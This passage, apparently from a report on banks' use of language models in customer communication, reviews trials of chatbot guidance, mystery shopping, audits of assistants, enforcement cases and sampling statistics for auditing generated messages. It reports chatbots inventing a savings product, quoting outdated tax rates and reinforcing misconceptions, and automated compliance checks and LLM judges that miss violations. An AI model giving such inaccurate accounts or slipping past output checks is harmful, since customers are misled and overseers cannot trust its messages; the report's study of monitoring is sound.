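In the main trial, participants played someone who had emergency savings, could put away £200 a month, would not need the money for a year and wanted the best rate on cash. They chose between an easy access account, a fixed term account, a cash ISA and a regular saver, which was the right answer.

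Before choosing, one group could read a web page of questions and answers written by people. A second group could also open a chatbot, and a third had only the chatbot. The chatbot was a simulation that showed text a model had written in advance. Participants could pick from three follow-up questions but could not type their own.

| | Web page only | Web page and chatbot | Chatbot only |
|---|---|---|---|
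| Chose the right account | 49% | 48% | 37% |
| Correct answers about savings accounts | 85% | 85% | 83% |
| Correct answers about compound interest | 87% | 88% | 86% |
| Opened the chatbot | n/a | 58% | 74% |

Adding the chatbot to the web page did not help people choose the right account. The one-point difference was not statistically significant. The researchers designed the trial to detect a change of about four points, so they are unlikely to have missed a large benefit. Replacing the page with the chatbot reduced the share of right choices by 12 points.

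Part of that drop probably came from people who never opened the chatbot and so saw no guidance at all. Suppose that this 26% guessed among the four accounts, and that the other 74% did as well as people with the web page. The share of right choices would then have been

0.74 × 49% + 0.26 × 25% ≈ 43%,

which is six points below the web page, not 12. The chatbot's wording or format probably accounts for the rest. Even participants who asked it at least one follow-up question chose correctly only 40% of the time, although they were presumably more interested than average. The trial changed wording and format together, so it can't show which was to blame. Ahmed and colleagues suspect that the chatbot's larger blocks of text were part of the problem.

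The researchers had reviewed the chatbot's text for accuracy and relevance and picked the best versions, so it had already passed a check similar to a principal's pre-use approval. A bank that used a comprehension quiz would also have missed the problem, because it would have seen a two-point loss from switching to the chatbot but not the 12-point loss in choices. A survey of attitudes would have been even more misleading, because people offered the chatbot were more willing to use one for financial decisions later.

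The trial covered one product and an invented saver, and participants had to use a desktop or laptop computer. A live model might do better because customers could ask about whatever they didn't understand, or worse because nobody would have reviewed its answers.

### Later trials

Some later trials have used live conversations. In *Breaking Bad Financial Habits* (Ross, So and Lo, 2026), US adults talked with GPT-4o about a financial misconception they held, such as the belief that past performance reliably predicts markets. They rated their agreement with the misconception from −100 to 100 before and after the conversation.

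In the second of three studies (721 participants after exclusions), a chatbot instructed to correct the misconception reduced agreement with it by about 49 points more than an unrelated task did. A chatbot instructed only to discuss the belief had no detectable average effect, but 27.6% of the people who used it moved at least five points further towards the misconception, compared with 10.8% of those who did the unrelated task.

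This is awkward for a bank that avoids giving advice by keeping its assistant neutral. If a customer writes, "It made 9% a year, so it should do that again," she may take a polite, neutral reply as agreement. The bank could instruct the assistant to correct her, since explaining that past returns are a poor guide to future ones is not in itself a personal recommendation.

The comparison between the two chatbots has flaws, though. Only the corrective chatbot's conversations ran for several turns, and the researchers excluded 24% of its users, partly for straying off topic, but only 1% of the other chatbot's users. GPT-4o also gave inconsistent answers about whether some of the misconceptions were true. Newer models may challenge misconceptions more reliably without special instructions.

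In the third study, explanations pitched well below a person's self-rated financial knowledge corrected misconceptions by about 29 points less than explanations that matched it, and people found them less convincing. A bank that rewrote every message for a nine-year-old might lose the attention of customers who know more. The corrections in the first study lasted at least ten days, but Ross and colleagues measured what people said they believed, not what they did with their money.

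*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured choices instead. In its experiment, 400 South Koreans with workplace pensions divided a hypothetical balance among eleven products, saw either an aggressive or a conservative AI recommendation, and could then revise their choices. About 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to people's final portfolios, and adding a short rationale made no detectable difference. In the experiment by Bakshi and colleagues, changing one answer about risk moved the recommended share of stocks by 24 to 35 percentage points. If customers followed that advice to the same degree as the South Korean savers, the share of stocks in their portfolios would move by about 9 to 13 percentage points. This is a rough estimate because the two experiments differ in many ways.

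People also follow bad advice. The University of Bayreuth (2026) reported an experiment in which participants earned more for better investment decisions and could get help from an AI chatbot, a bank's AI chatbot or a human adviser. AI advice helped participants when it was correct but strongly misled them when it was biased. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How can LLMs reduce our own biases* (2025) reported a trial with 3,793 UK and US adults in which AI advice reduced some common errors in everyday reasoning but could also supply "a specious rationale for an unsound choice". A firm therefore can't rely on customers to notice bad recommendations that its output checks miss.

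### Mystery shopping at banks and lenders

Randomised trials can isolate a cause, but these trials put people in artificial settings. Mystery shopping tests the systems that customers really use, though usually with small samples. The Lending Standards Board (LSB), an independent body that oversees voluntary standards for financial firms, had 190 shoppers contact ten banks and lenders by webchat for *Customer outcomes in digital communication journeys* (2025). The shoppers raised issues such as account charges, a change of circumstances or trouble with the cost of living, and then scored the chat.

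The table compares chatbots with human agents. The 77% figure comes from the LSB's press release, which appeared in Credit Connect's *Financial services providers’ webchats are inconsistent in meeting customer needs* (2025).

| Shopper's view of the chat | Chatbot | Human agent |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful or very helpful | 41% | 77% |
| Felt confident about next steps | 54% | 82% |
| Picked up signs of financial difficulty | 57% | 73% |
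| Picked up signs of vulnerability | 31% | 50% |

The LSB also asked shoppers whether they felt the chat had understood their circumstances. For chatbots, its report gives 65% but its press release gives 35%, so that result is best ignored until the LSB corrects one of them.

The LSB published no count of chats by type, but a standard formula indicates how many it would have needed. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of chats of each type is about

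n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The required n is about 25 for helpfulness, so 190 chats were probably enough. It is about 100 for vulnerability and 135 for financial difficulty, and presumably only some of the 190 chats involved either problem, so those two differences are much less certain. Shoppers also usually had to get past a chatbot before they reached a person, so the two sets of chats may not have involved the same problems.

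A bigger difficulty in using these results to judge language models is that most of the chatbots used set menus and fixed replies. In one example, a customer writes that he has lost his job and may struggle to pay, and the chatbot twice fails to understand. A current language model would almost certainly understand him. The LSB's results are therefore evidence about the older systems that language models may replace, and about the standard that human agents set.

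They do bear on whether a firm should let a model write its replies. Of the experiences that shoppers rated excellent, 89% allowed some free-flowing dialogue. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all chats allowed it, but shoppers' comments make it fairly clear that they wanted to describe the problem in their own words. The LSB notes that a chatbot can accept free text and still answer with templated wording, so a bank that sends only approved answers could let customers do this.

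The shoppers were unusually confident with technology. Seven in ten rated their confidence at 10 out of 10, and nobody rated it below 5. Less confident customers would probably find the chatbots harder to use. The shoppers also scored how well they were treated in a chat, not whether the chatbot's statements about products were true, so a friendly chatbot that misquoted an interest rate could have scored well.

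Two accounts of organisations' own tools are more encouraging, but limited. Alexis Stevens, of the charity Money and Mental Health, describes a mystery shop of a bank's in-app chat. The chatbot recognised that the shopper had disclosed a mental health problem and passed the conversation to staff within about a minute. This was one conversation, at a bank the charity had worked with for years. Quietroom's *How pension scheme members use generative AI chatbots* (2025) describes PensionsChat, a generative chatbot for members of Ford's UK pension schemes. Ford's team first ran an experiment to test whether such a tool could answer accurately without moving from guidance into advice. The results "exceeded expectations", but the experiment was not an independent audit.

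### Audits of general-purpose assistants

Which?, a British consumer organisation, has tested the general-purpose AI assistants that customers may consult instead of their bank. Its *ChatGPT and Gemini among AI tools giving risky consumer advice* reports that in September 2025 researchers asked six tools 40 questions across four subject areas, including money, and experts marked the answers. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity.

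One question included a deliberate mistake, asking how to invest a "£25k annual ISA allowance". The allowance is £20,000, but ChatGPT and Copilot gave advice without correcting the figure. A bank's rule engine could easily catch this if it checked amounts in the customer's question as well as in the answer.

In a 2026 investigation, Which? asked the free versions of five AI tools 15 personal finance questions. Accuracy scores ranged from 58% for ChatGPT and Perplexity to 67% for Gemini. These scores are average marks, not the share of answers that were correct. When researchers asked for the best savings rates, ChatGPT invented a product. Copilot and Google's AI Overviews quoted capital gains tax rates that had been out of date since October 2024. Several answers about investing left out basic information such as the risks, which a bank's promotion would have to include.

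Google objected that 15 questions were not a representative sample, and OpenAI said that its own tests with search switched on had produced different results. Google's objection is a good reason not to rank the tools by a few percentage points, but an invented savings account is still a serious error. Neither audit can show how often a bank's assistant would make errors, because that assistant may use a stronger model and should be working from approved documents.

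### What people believe about their protection

A customer also needs to know who is responsible if the advice is bad. Only 40% of consumers in the Mills Review's survey knew that they would have no formal recourse after bad investment advice from a general-purpose tool. The FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026) reports that another 39% didn't know, and the remaining 21% wrongly thought that they could take the matter to the Financial Ombudsman Service, that the provider would have to consider their complaint fairly, or both.

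Among the 900 respondents who had used AI for their finances, 41% held at least one of these mistaken beliefs. Another 39% gave the right answer, about the same share as among everyone else, but only 20% said they didn't know. Using the tools may make people wrongly confident that they are protected, or people who already assume they are protected may be more willing to use them. A single survey can't separate the two explanations.

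A customer who gets misleading advice from her own bank's chatbot, unlike one who gets it from a general-purpose tool, can complain to the bank and then to the Ombudsman. If she doesn't know this, she may trust a general-purpose tool too much, or fail to complain about her bank when she is entitled to.

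## Documented failures and enforcement cases

As of early December 2026, no British or American financial regulator appears to have publicly sanctioned a firm for a message that a language model wrote to a customer. The published cases concern older chatbots and automated advisers, false claims about using AI, and promotions that people wrote. Much the same rules apply to generated text, so these cases are a fair guide to what a regulator would punish and which controls tend to fail, but they provide little evidence of how often models make mistakes.

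### Generated messages

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), comes from outside finance. In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. The reply linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel, and Air Canada cited that page when it refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and ordered it to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

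The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected this argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason why Moffatt should have to check one part of the site against another. By the same reasoning, a link to the correct figure would probably do little to protect a bank whose assistant misstated an exit charge. The decision does not bind British or American courts, and the chatbot may not have used a language model. But comparing the chatbot's answers with the published policy would have caught the error, and that control applies to any chatbot.

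Firms disclose very little about their own errors. Ryt Bank is an exception in reporting a hallucination rate of under 1.5%, which could mean up to 1,500 wrong answers in every 100,000. But the bank did not publish the false statements or report whether anyone lost money, so it is unclear which rules, if any, they broke or whether they harmed customers.

### Scripted chat and automated advice

Older chatbots mostly failed by not helping customers. In January 2025 David Birch, a financial technology commentator, asked Virgin Money's chatbot about merging two ISAs, and it rebuked him for using the word "virgin". A filter for abusive language had evidently made no exception for the bank's own name. Fortune (2025) reported that the bank's newer chatbot, Redi, did not repeat the mistake. The Financial Ombudsman Service's decision *DRN-5841033* concerns a Santander customer who needed his full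 credit card number but didn't have the card. The chatbot couldn't help him, and he gave up on the telephone system after about three and a half minutes. Santander apologised and gave him the number.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's 2023 report on chatbots described similar complaints from Americans who were stuck in loops of unhelpful replies. The report announced no penalties, and it is now mainly of historical interest because it covers a period when few banks had put language models in front of customers. These failures concern customer support more than promotion or disclosure, and an output check that looked only for false claims would miss unhelpful replies such as "Sorry, I didn't understand that."

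Automated advisers have paid much larger sums. The SEC brought four notable cases under the Investment Advisers Act:

| Adviser | What it told customers | What the SEC found | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthfront (2018) | It monitored accounts for wash sales, repurchases that can cancel the tax benefit of selling at a loss | It did not monitor for them, and they occurred in at least 31% of the accounts in its tax-loss programme | $250,000 |
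| Hedgeable (2018) | Its clients had earned more than clients of two rival robo-advisers | The comparison used fewer than 4% of its client accounts, which had above-average returns | $80,000 |
| Charles Schwab (2022) | A disciplined method determined how much cash portfolios held | Its own data showed that the cash would lower returns in most market conditions, while its affiliated bank profited from lending it out | $187 million |
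| Titan (2023) | A crypto strategy had "annualized" returns of up to 2,700% | The figure assumed that three weeks' performance would continue for a year | About $1.04 million |

None of the four admitted or denied the findings. In each case software managed the portfolios, but the misleading words were ordinary marketing or disclosure text. The failures were therefore in checking the text against the facts. Nobody at Wealthfront made sure the software did what the sentence described, and nothing in the sentence alone would have caused a classifier to flag it.

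Titan's case, the SEC's first under the current Marketing Rule, involved a number that was probably correct as arithmetic. A gain of about 21% in three weeks, repeated for a year, gives

1.212^(52/3) ≈ 28,

or 28 times the original investment, a gain of 2,700%. As with the Growth ISA's 9%, a rule engine that recalculated the figure would approve it. The check also has to ask how long a period the figure covers.

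The savings app Hello Digit told customers that its algorithm would never transfer more than they could afford, but the transfers caused overdrafts, and the company often refused to reimburse the resulting fees. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found this deceptive and imposed a $2.7 million penalty, plus compensation for customers. A bank would make a similar false promise if its AI-written messages included "you'll never pay a fee" when its fee system could still charge one.

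### False claims about using AI

In March 2024, the SEC announced settlements with two advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, over false claims about AI. Delphia had told clients that its algorithms used their data, such as spending and social media activity, to help pick investments, but it had not built that capability. Global Predictions called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and, the SEC found, misrepresented the AI-driven forecasts it advertised. The SEC also found that both firms had broken the Marketing Rule. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

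Clients were harmed because they chose an adviser based on false information. The SEC did not have to show that they lost money. Much as at Wealthfront, there was no control to compare the marketing text with what the engineers had built.

Lawyers often call false claims about using AI "AI washing". Delphia's problem was that the AI it described did not exist. Lists of AI enforcement cases tend to include AI washing, so they give the impression that regulators have punished more bad AI output than they have. The cases still matter for generated messages, because if a customer asks her bank's assistant how the bank chooses investments and the model invents a sophisticated AI system, the bank has made a similar false claim even though no one in marketing wrote it.

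### Promotions that people wrote

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Cleo AI, whose app offers cash advances. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025) alleges that Cleo advertised advances of up to $250 on its cheaper subscription plan but limited first-time users to $100. Only 0.3% of the plan's subscribers who obtained an advance received $250, and most got less than $45. Customers learned the amount only after subscribing. Those who wanted the money "today" had to pay an extra $3.99 to $9.99, and it might still not arrive until the next day. Until at least late 2023, customers who owed money on an advance could not cancel their subscriptions through the app.

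The FTC announced that Cleo AI agreed to pay $17 million to settle allegations that it engaged in deception under the FTC Act and breached a law on online subscriptions. The complaint mentions AI only as the system that decided whether to offer an advance and how large it should be. It contains no allegation that a language model wrote anything.

Some versions of Cleo's sign-up screen disclosed the limits and the express fee in smaller or paler type. The FTC argued that the fee footnote could not correct the misleading overall impression, but a program that searched the text for the disclosure would have found it and approved the screen. In March 2021, an employee noticed that Cleo's automatic replies promised express payouts "within the same day" and asked whether this was wrong, because payment could take 24 hours. The FTC alleged that Cleo kept making the claim, which suggests that the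 company had no effective process for correcting errors its staff noticed.

FINRA's case against the broker M1 Finance involved thousands of differently worded messages that nobody at the firm had read, a problem that an unsupervised language model could also create. M1 paid about 1,700 social media influencers to promote it, and customers opened more than 39,000 accounts through their links. Some posts were not fair and balanced. For example, one influencer told followers that they could repay a margin loan (money borrowed to invest) whenever they liked, although M1 could demand repayment. No principal at M1 had approved the posts before use, and the firm had not kept copies of them. In March 2024, FINRA fined M1 $850,000, or about $22 per account.

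Regulators can also punish firms without evidence that any message misled anyone. According to LeapRate's *First Citizens Investor Services Fined by FINRA* (2026), FINRA fined the broker $500,000 for breaking the supervision rule by leaving over 3.5 million staff emails unreviewed. People wrote those emails, but a broker that let a model send millions of messages without a working review process could face the same charge.

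Human approval does not guarantee compliance. In May 2026 the FCA published a review of ten authorised firms that approve promotions for unauthorised businesses. Some had approved unsubstantiated claims or let retail investors see promotions meant for professionals, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA review of financial promotion approvers* (2026). Others relied on third parties' templates instead of checking properly. One firm had to carry out a remediation exercise, and some websites had to block retail customers. Banks that plan to rely on templates face a similar risk if nobody properly checks each template for the specific product before approving it.

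Firms amend or withdraw many more promotions than result in fines. The FCA's *Financial promotions data 2024* (2025) reports that authorised firms amended or withdrew 19,766 promotions in 2024 after the regulator intervened, up from 10,008 in 2023. Claims management companies, which seek compensation on customers' behalf, accounted for 46% of the 2024 total. One firm withdrew 6,792 promotions in the third quarter, many of them old ones that it removed as a precaution, according to the FCA's *Financial promotions quarterly data 2024 Q3*. Without those withdrawals, the annual total would have been about 13,000, a rise of 30% instead of 97.5%.

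The FCA does not give the total number of promotions it reviewed, so a breach rate can't be calculated from these figures. The figures also don't separate AI-generated promotions from others. In July 2026 the FCA's *Previous financial promotions data* listed nothing later than 2024, which makes it hard to tell whether withdrawals have risen as firms have adopted language models.

Unauthorised promoters can face prosecution. The FCA's *Influencers fined for issuing unauthorised financial promotions* reports that seven influencers pleaded guilty to promoting an unauthorised foreign exchange scheme, and that the largest individual fine was £3,750. They had not obtained approval from an authorised firm. Their fines totalled £7,082, while the FCA had spent almost £250,000 on two operations against influencers by July 2026 (Nelson, 2026, *Cost of FCA action over illegal finfluencer promotions hits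 almost £250,000*). The comparison is rough because only one of those operations led to the seven convictions, but it suggests why a regulator might prefer a takedown request to a trial.

The FCA took 74 enforcement actions against influencers in 2025, up from 27 in 2024, according to Baxter in *FCA finfluencer enforcement action increases 174% in 2025*. In an international operation that began in April 2026, the FCA found 1,267 illegal adverts that had reached at least 2.3 million UK accounts on Meta's platforms. The FCA (2026) reported that 66% of them came from firms or people already on its public warning list.

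### Few breaches, or few public cases

One possible reason for the lack of sanctions over generated text is that few generated messages have broken the rules. FINRA found that firms mostly use generative AI for internal work, and some firms that use it with customers restrict it to approved text. A large failure would also be hard to hide. If a bank emailed a false interest rate to 40,000 savers, many would check it against their statements and complain, and some would probably tell a newspaper. So the public record is reasonable evidence that no bank has yet had a very large and obvious failure of this kind.

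It is much weaker evidence about small or subtle breaches. A customer who receives the Growth ISA message without a risk warning has no reason to complain until the fund falls, and may then blame the market. If she complains, the public figures will probably not show the cause. UK financial firms received 1.87 million complaints in the second half of 2025, according to the FCA's *Firm complaints data 2025 H2 (1 July to 31 December 2025)* (2026). The FCA groups these complaints by product, which doesn't show whether a model wrote the message that prompted one.

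Regulators also have trouble seeing the messages. In 2024 the FCA used data tools to assess about 480,000 new websites, which led to reviews of just over 3,700 sites and social media platforms and more than 1,600 alerts. It could do this because the websites were public, whereas a chatbot's reply inside a banking app is visible only to the customer and the firm, unless the firm keeps a copy and the regulator asks for it. PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026) describes AI record-keeping as a familiar regulatory problem. Ryt Bank discards prompts, which shows how evidence can be lost.

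The public may never hear of a breach the FCA finds, because the FCA says its casework usually involves confidential information. Although firms changed many promotions in 2024, the FCA accepted voluntary restrictions from only 18 firms and imposed restrictions on two. Linklaters' *FCA releases latest stats on enforcement* describes the FCA's approach as favouring supervisory intervention, with full investigations only for the most serious suspected harm. The FCA's *Enforcement data* records 265 new intervention cases in 2025/26, excluding some simpler voluntary agreements. A bank that sent a few thousand misleading AI-generated emails, corrected them and compensated customers could well avoid a public order.

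Enforcement is slow too. Schwab's misleading disclosures ended in November 2018, and the SEC's order came in June 2022. UK promotion rules began to cover cryptoassets in October 2023, and the FCA publicised its first enforcement action under them in February 2026, according to Davis and Lakeman (2026). A firm that started using a model to write to customers in 2025 might not face a public sanction until 2027 or 2028. The FCA's *Annual report and accounts 2025/26* (2026) shows 11 open enforcement cases under the Consumer Duty at the end of March 2026, up from one a year earlier. The FCA has not given enough detail to show whether any of these cases involves AI-generated messages, and none of the completed cases it highlighted does.

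In the US, the SEC's priorities have also changed. *FINRA Enforcement in the SEC’s “Back to Basics” Era* (Wingfield, 2026) calls the commission's agenda under its chairman, Paul Atkins, "back to basics" and warns brokers not to read it as a change in what regulators care about. But if the SEC reserves its lawyers for other cases, it will issue fewer orders about chatbots, whether or not the chatbots improve.

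A short calculation illustrates how many breaches could lie behind an empty record. Suppose that one breach in 1,000 leads to a public sanction, and that each case is independent. The real share is unknown. The chance that 500 breaches would produce no public sanction is

0.999^500 ≈ 0.61.

On that assumption, an empty record would be unsurprising after hundreds of breaches, but the chance of one falls below 1% after 5,000. If only one breach in 10,000 became public, the record would still be empty about 61% of the time after 5,000 breaches.

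The FCA's figures show that an ordinary promotion breach usually ends in private correction, so a generated one probably does too. The absence of fines is therefore a poor reason for a bank to believe that its messages comply. It does not show that there are many hidden breaches either, since an assistant that made no mistakes would also draw no fines. The FCA could reduce this uncertainty with fairly little effort. It could ask whether a model wrote the message whenever a firm withdraws a promotion or reports its complaints, and publish the totals.

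## Whether compliance can be verified across millions of messages

A bank that sends a million generated messages can verify some requirements in every message, such as the presence of a required warning. For rules that call for judgement, like overall balance, it can only estimate how often its messages break them. A sound estimate needs people to read a random sample, which must be larger when breaches are rarer. Language models can do some of this reading, but less than their accuracy scores suggest.

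### How often people break the rules

Messages that people wrote and a supervisor approved can serve as a baseline for judging AI-written ones. In Notice 26-14, FINRA reported what its staff found when they reviewed the retail communications that brokers had to file in 2023–2025. A principal had to approve each communication before it was filed.

| Filings | Number | Not fully compliant |
|---|---|---|
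| Filed after first use | 172,898 | 10% |
| Filed before first use | 4,501 | 24% |
| First-year firms' share of those filed before use | 1,295 | 69% |

The first-year firms account for 889 of the roughly 1,080 non-compliant communications filed before use. Without those firms, the non-compliance rate for communications filed before use would be about 6%, lower than the rate for those filed afterwards. New firms' inexperience therefore explains most of the 24% rate.

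The numbers are large enough that chance hardly affects the 10%. A bigger problem is that filings are not a random sample of what brokers send. Firms must file only certain kinds of communication, and about 87% of those filed after use concerned investment companies, such as mutual funds. Correspondence, which would include many individual chatbot replies, does not appear. Half of the 593 firms filed eight communications or fewer and the average was 299, so a small number of firms supplied most of the data. Only 45% of the firms that joined FINRA in those years filed anything as new members.

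It is hard to tell which way this skews the results. Firms know that FINRA's staff will read their filings, so they probably take extra care over them. But FINRA counts technical faults as well as misleading claims, and a long fund brochure has many more places for a fault than a two-sentence reply. A bank therefore can't conclude that a model with a 5% error rate writes better than people. To find out, it could have reviewers grade model-written and employee-written replies to the same questions without knowing which were which. The filings do show that many faults remain after a qualified person approves a communication.

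### An example with a million messages

Suppose a bank generates 1,000,000 messages, of which 0.5% break a rule, and its output check catches 85% of the violations and wrongly flags 3% of the compliant messages. The assumed 85% recall is probably generous, since Dou and colleagues' FinGuard model reached an F1 of about 85 on answers, and that was in a test set where 31% of the answers were violations.

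| | Breaks a rule | Complies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check flags the message | 4,250 | 29,850 | 34,100 |
| Check passes the message | 750 | 965,150 | 965,900 |
| Total | 5,000 | 995,000 | 1,000,000 |

Precision is about 12%, so seven of every eight flagged messages are false alarms. Reading every flagged message would take one employee about 15 working weeks at one minute each. A bank of any size can afford that, but a reviewer who sees so many false alarms may start releasing messages too readily.

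If the bank releases everything the check passes, the missed-breach rate is 750 in 965,900, or about 0.08%. Even at this low rate, the bank has broken the rule 750 times, because COBS 4.2 applies to each message. If the recipients of those messages each moved £10,000 into the Growth ISA, they would have invested £7.5 million in total without seeing a risk warning. A low rate can help show that the bank took reasonable steps, which matters if a customer sues for damages.

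The bank can count the 34,100 flags in its logs but not the 750 misses, because nothing distinguishes those messages from the others it released. It can't calculate the number of misses from the check's recall alone, since that number also depends on how often the model breaks a rule. If 2% of drafts were breaches, the same check would miss 3,000 of them, and the missed-breach rate would be about 0.3%. To estimate how many breaches were missed, someone has to read a sample of the released messages.

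### How many messages to read

If a share p of released messages break a rule, the chance that a random sample of n contains no breach is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the bank needs a sample large enough that, at a rate of 0.1%, it would come back clean no more than 5% of the time:

0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995.

As a rule of thumb, finding no violations in a sample of n messages puts the violation rate below about 3/n. Reading 2,995 short messages takes about 50 hours, which seems little time to spend on bounding the rate across almost a million.

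The sample has to contain no breaches, and at the true rate of 0.08% the chance of that is about 10%. So although the bank meets its target of 0.1%, about nine times out of ten the sample will contain at least one breach and the bank won't be able to claim that it meets the target. One breach wouldn't show that the bank had missed the target either, so the result would be inconclusive.

With a larger sample, the bank could find some breaches and still show that its breach rate is below 0.1%. But a true rate of 0.08% is so close to that limit that the bank would have to read about 115,000 messages to have an 80% chance of showing this, which is about a year's work for one employee. Improving the system is more practical. If the true rate were 0.01%, a sample of 2,995 messages would contain no breaches 74% of the time.

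A clean sample can provide almost no evidence of compliance if it is too small. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to safety tests of AI models. If a model's rate of harmful answers is either 0.1% or 0.05%, a clean result on 520 test prompts only multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.77. Ruling out a rate of 1% or higher at the usual 95% confidence level takes just 299 clean results. Kaur also stresses that tests must represent real use. A clean sample from the Growth ISA email campaign would not show whether chats in which customers mention a debt or a bereavement comply.

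If the bank wants to make the 0.1% claim separately for ten customer groups, it needs 2,995 messages sent to each group, or about 30,000 in total. The groups that matter most under the Consumer Duty may receive fewer than 2,995 messages in a year, in which case the bank would have to accept a looser claim about them.

The 95% figure also assumes that the bank fixes the sample size in advance. If its staff check the tally every Friday and stop once it looks good enough, they will make false claims more than 5% of the time. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a method that lets auditors check results as they go, with a guarantee that holds whenever they stop.

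### Choosing which messages to read

Staff who review a simple random sample spend most of their time on messages that are very unlikely to break a rule, such as confirmations of a new address. In stratified sampling, the bank divides its messages into groups, samples each group at random, and weights the results by group size.

Suppose a tenth of the released messages mention an investment, and these contain 600 of the 750 missed breaches. The breach rate is then about 0.62% among investment messages and 0.017% among the rest. Neyman allocation, the most efficient way to split the sample, takes more messages from strata that are larger or whose results vary more. Here it gives investment messages 40% of the sample. Staff would expect to find about eight breaches in a sample of 3,000 split this way, compared with two in a simple random sample of the same size. They could also match the precision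 of a simple random sample by reading half as many messages.

The weighting is essential. Eight breaches in 3,000 is 0.27%, more than three times the true rate, because the sample contains too many investment messages. The correct calculation is

0.1 × 0.62% + 0.9 × 0.017% ≈ 0.08%.

The bank can form strata by subject, by customer group, or by how confident a model is that the message complies. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) forms strata from a model's own reported confidence. The confidence doesn't have to be accurate, because the estimate relies on random sampling within each stratum, but a poor confidence score makes the sampling less efficient.

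Pinterest has used a related method every day for over a year to estimate how often users see content that breaks its policies. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. An item is more likely to be selected if it gets more views or a higher risk score from another model. Every item has some chance of selection, and the estimate gives less weight to items that had a high chance. In three policy areas, using the risk score multiplied the share of violations in the sample by 6 to 11.

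A bank could use its guard model's score like this, but it would need to avoid relying on it too heavily. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, moderate use of the score narrowed the margin of error by about 46%. Very strong use made the margin almost three times as wide as moderate use did, because a few low-scoring violations then carried very large weight. These are also the violations a bank most needs to know about, since its guard model rated them as very likely compliant.

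### Letting a language model do the reading

If an LLM judge could read all 965,900 released messages, the bank might not need a sample. Recent tests suggest that LLM judges can find most violations but make too many mistakes for the bank to treat their counts as accurate.

In *CompliBench*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested LLM judges on simulated contact-centre conversations, including 122 about insurance that averaged about 18 turns. They created violations by secretly changing the assistant's instructions and kept only the changes that one LLM judge missed, so the violations were harder to find than average. In the insurance conversations, Gemini 3 Pro flagged 95% of the violating turns and GPT-5 flagged 84%. But Gemini got every turn right in only 51% of the conversations and GPT-5 in 30%, a demanding standard because the judge also had to name the guideline that applied to each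 turn. Newer models would probably do better.

In the three industries tested, about 70% of the violations that GPT-5 missed occurred because it matched the assistant's reply to the wrong guideline. On compliant turns it was often too strict, for instance by insisting on exact wording where the guideline allowed a paraphrase. A model that does this would wrongly flag many past-performance warnings, because the FCA lets firms choose the words. *INSURE-Dial* (2026), a test based on calls about insurance benefits, also finds that models judge compliance reliably once someone has marked the relevant passage, but much less reliably when they have to find it themselves. A bank can help by having its software label which part of a conversation deals with charges, risk or eligibility.

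### Correcting for the judge's errors

When a judge's error rates are known, a standard formula can correct its count. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend one that two epidemiologists, Rogan and Gladen, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the terms used here, it is

true breach rate = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

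For the bank's million drafts, this gives

(0.0341 − 0.03) / (0.85 − 0.03) = 0.005,

or 0.5%, which is right. Without the correction, the bank might take the 3.41% of messages flagged as its breach rate, which would be almost seven times too high.

The formula is very sensitive to the false-positive rate when breaches are rare. If that rate were 3.2% instead of 3%, the same number of flags would imply that 0.26% of messages broke a rule, and if it were 2.8%, they would imply 0.74%. Staff would have to label about 28,000 compliant messages to know the false-positive rate to within 0.2 percentage points. If they read 28,000 random messages instead, they would know the breach rate to within about 0.08 points and wouldn't need the judge.

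In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 human labels produce a confidence interval 10 percentage points wide. That may be good enough for comparing two chatbots, but it is too wide to check a target of 0.1%. They also suggest labelling a small pilot set first, then collecting more labels of whichever type adds most to the uncertainty, which for the bank would be labels of compliant messages. Pinterest's team tunes the judge's instructions mainly to reduce false positives. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a policy and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of the violations it counts will be false.

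In prediction-powered inference, the judge labels every message and people label a random sample. The average difference between the human and machine labels in the sample is then used to correct the machine's total. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents a software library for this. But with the example's figures, the best version of this correction would reduce human reading by only about a tenth, because so few of the judge's flags are right. Sampling flagged and unflagged messages separately, and reading a larger share of the flagged ones, would reduce it by about 70%, so the judge is much more useful for deciding what people should read than for replacing them.

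A bank can't estimate how many violations its output check missed by applying a correction formula to the check's own results. The formula needs some flagged messages to work from, and the released messages include none, because a flag would have stopped them. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes a similar problem at a company whose AI agent takes food and drink orders. The agent's automated quality gate failed none of 100 test conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects.

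In a set of 220 conversations, the LLM judge wrote notes about a suspected bug in 125, but the software that decided whether a conversation passed never read the judge's scores. A bank could detect a fault like this by regularly testing its compliance checker with messages that contain known breaches, such as a Growth ISA email without a risk warning, and confirming that the system blocks them.

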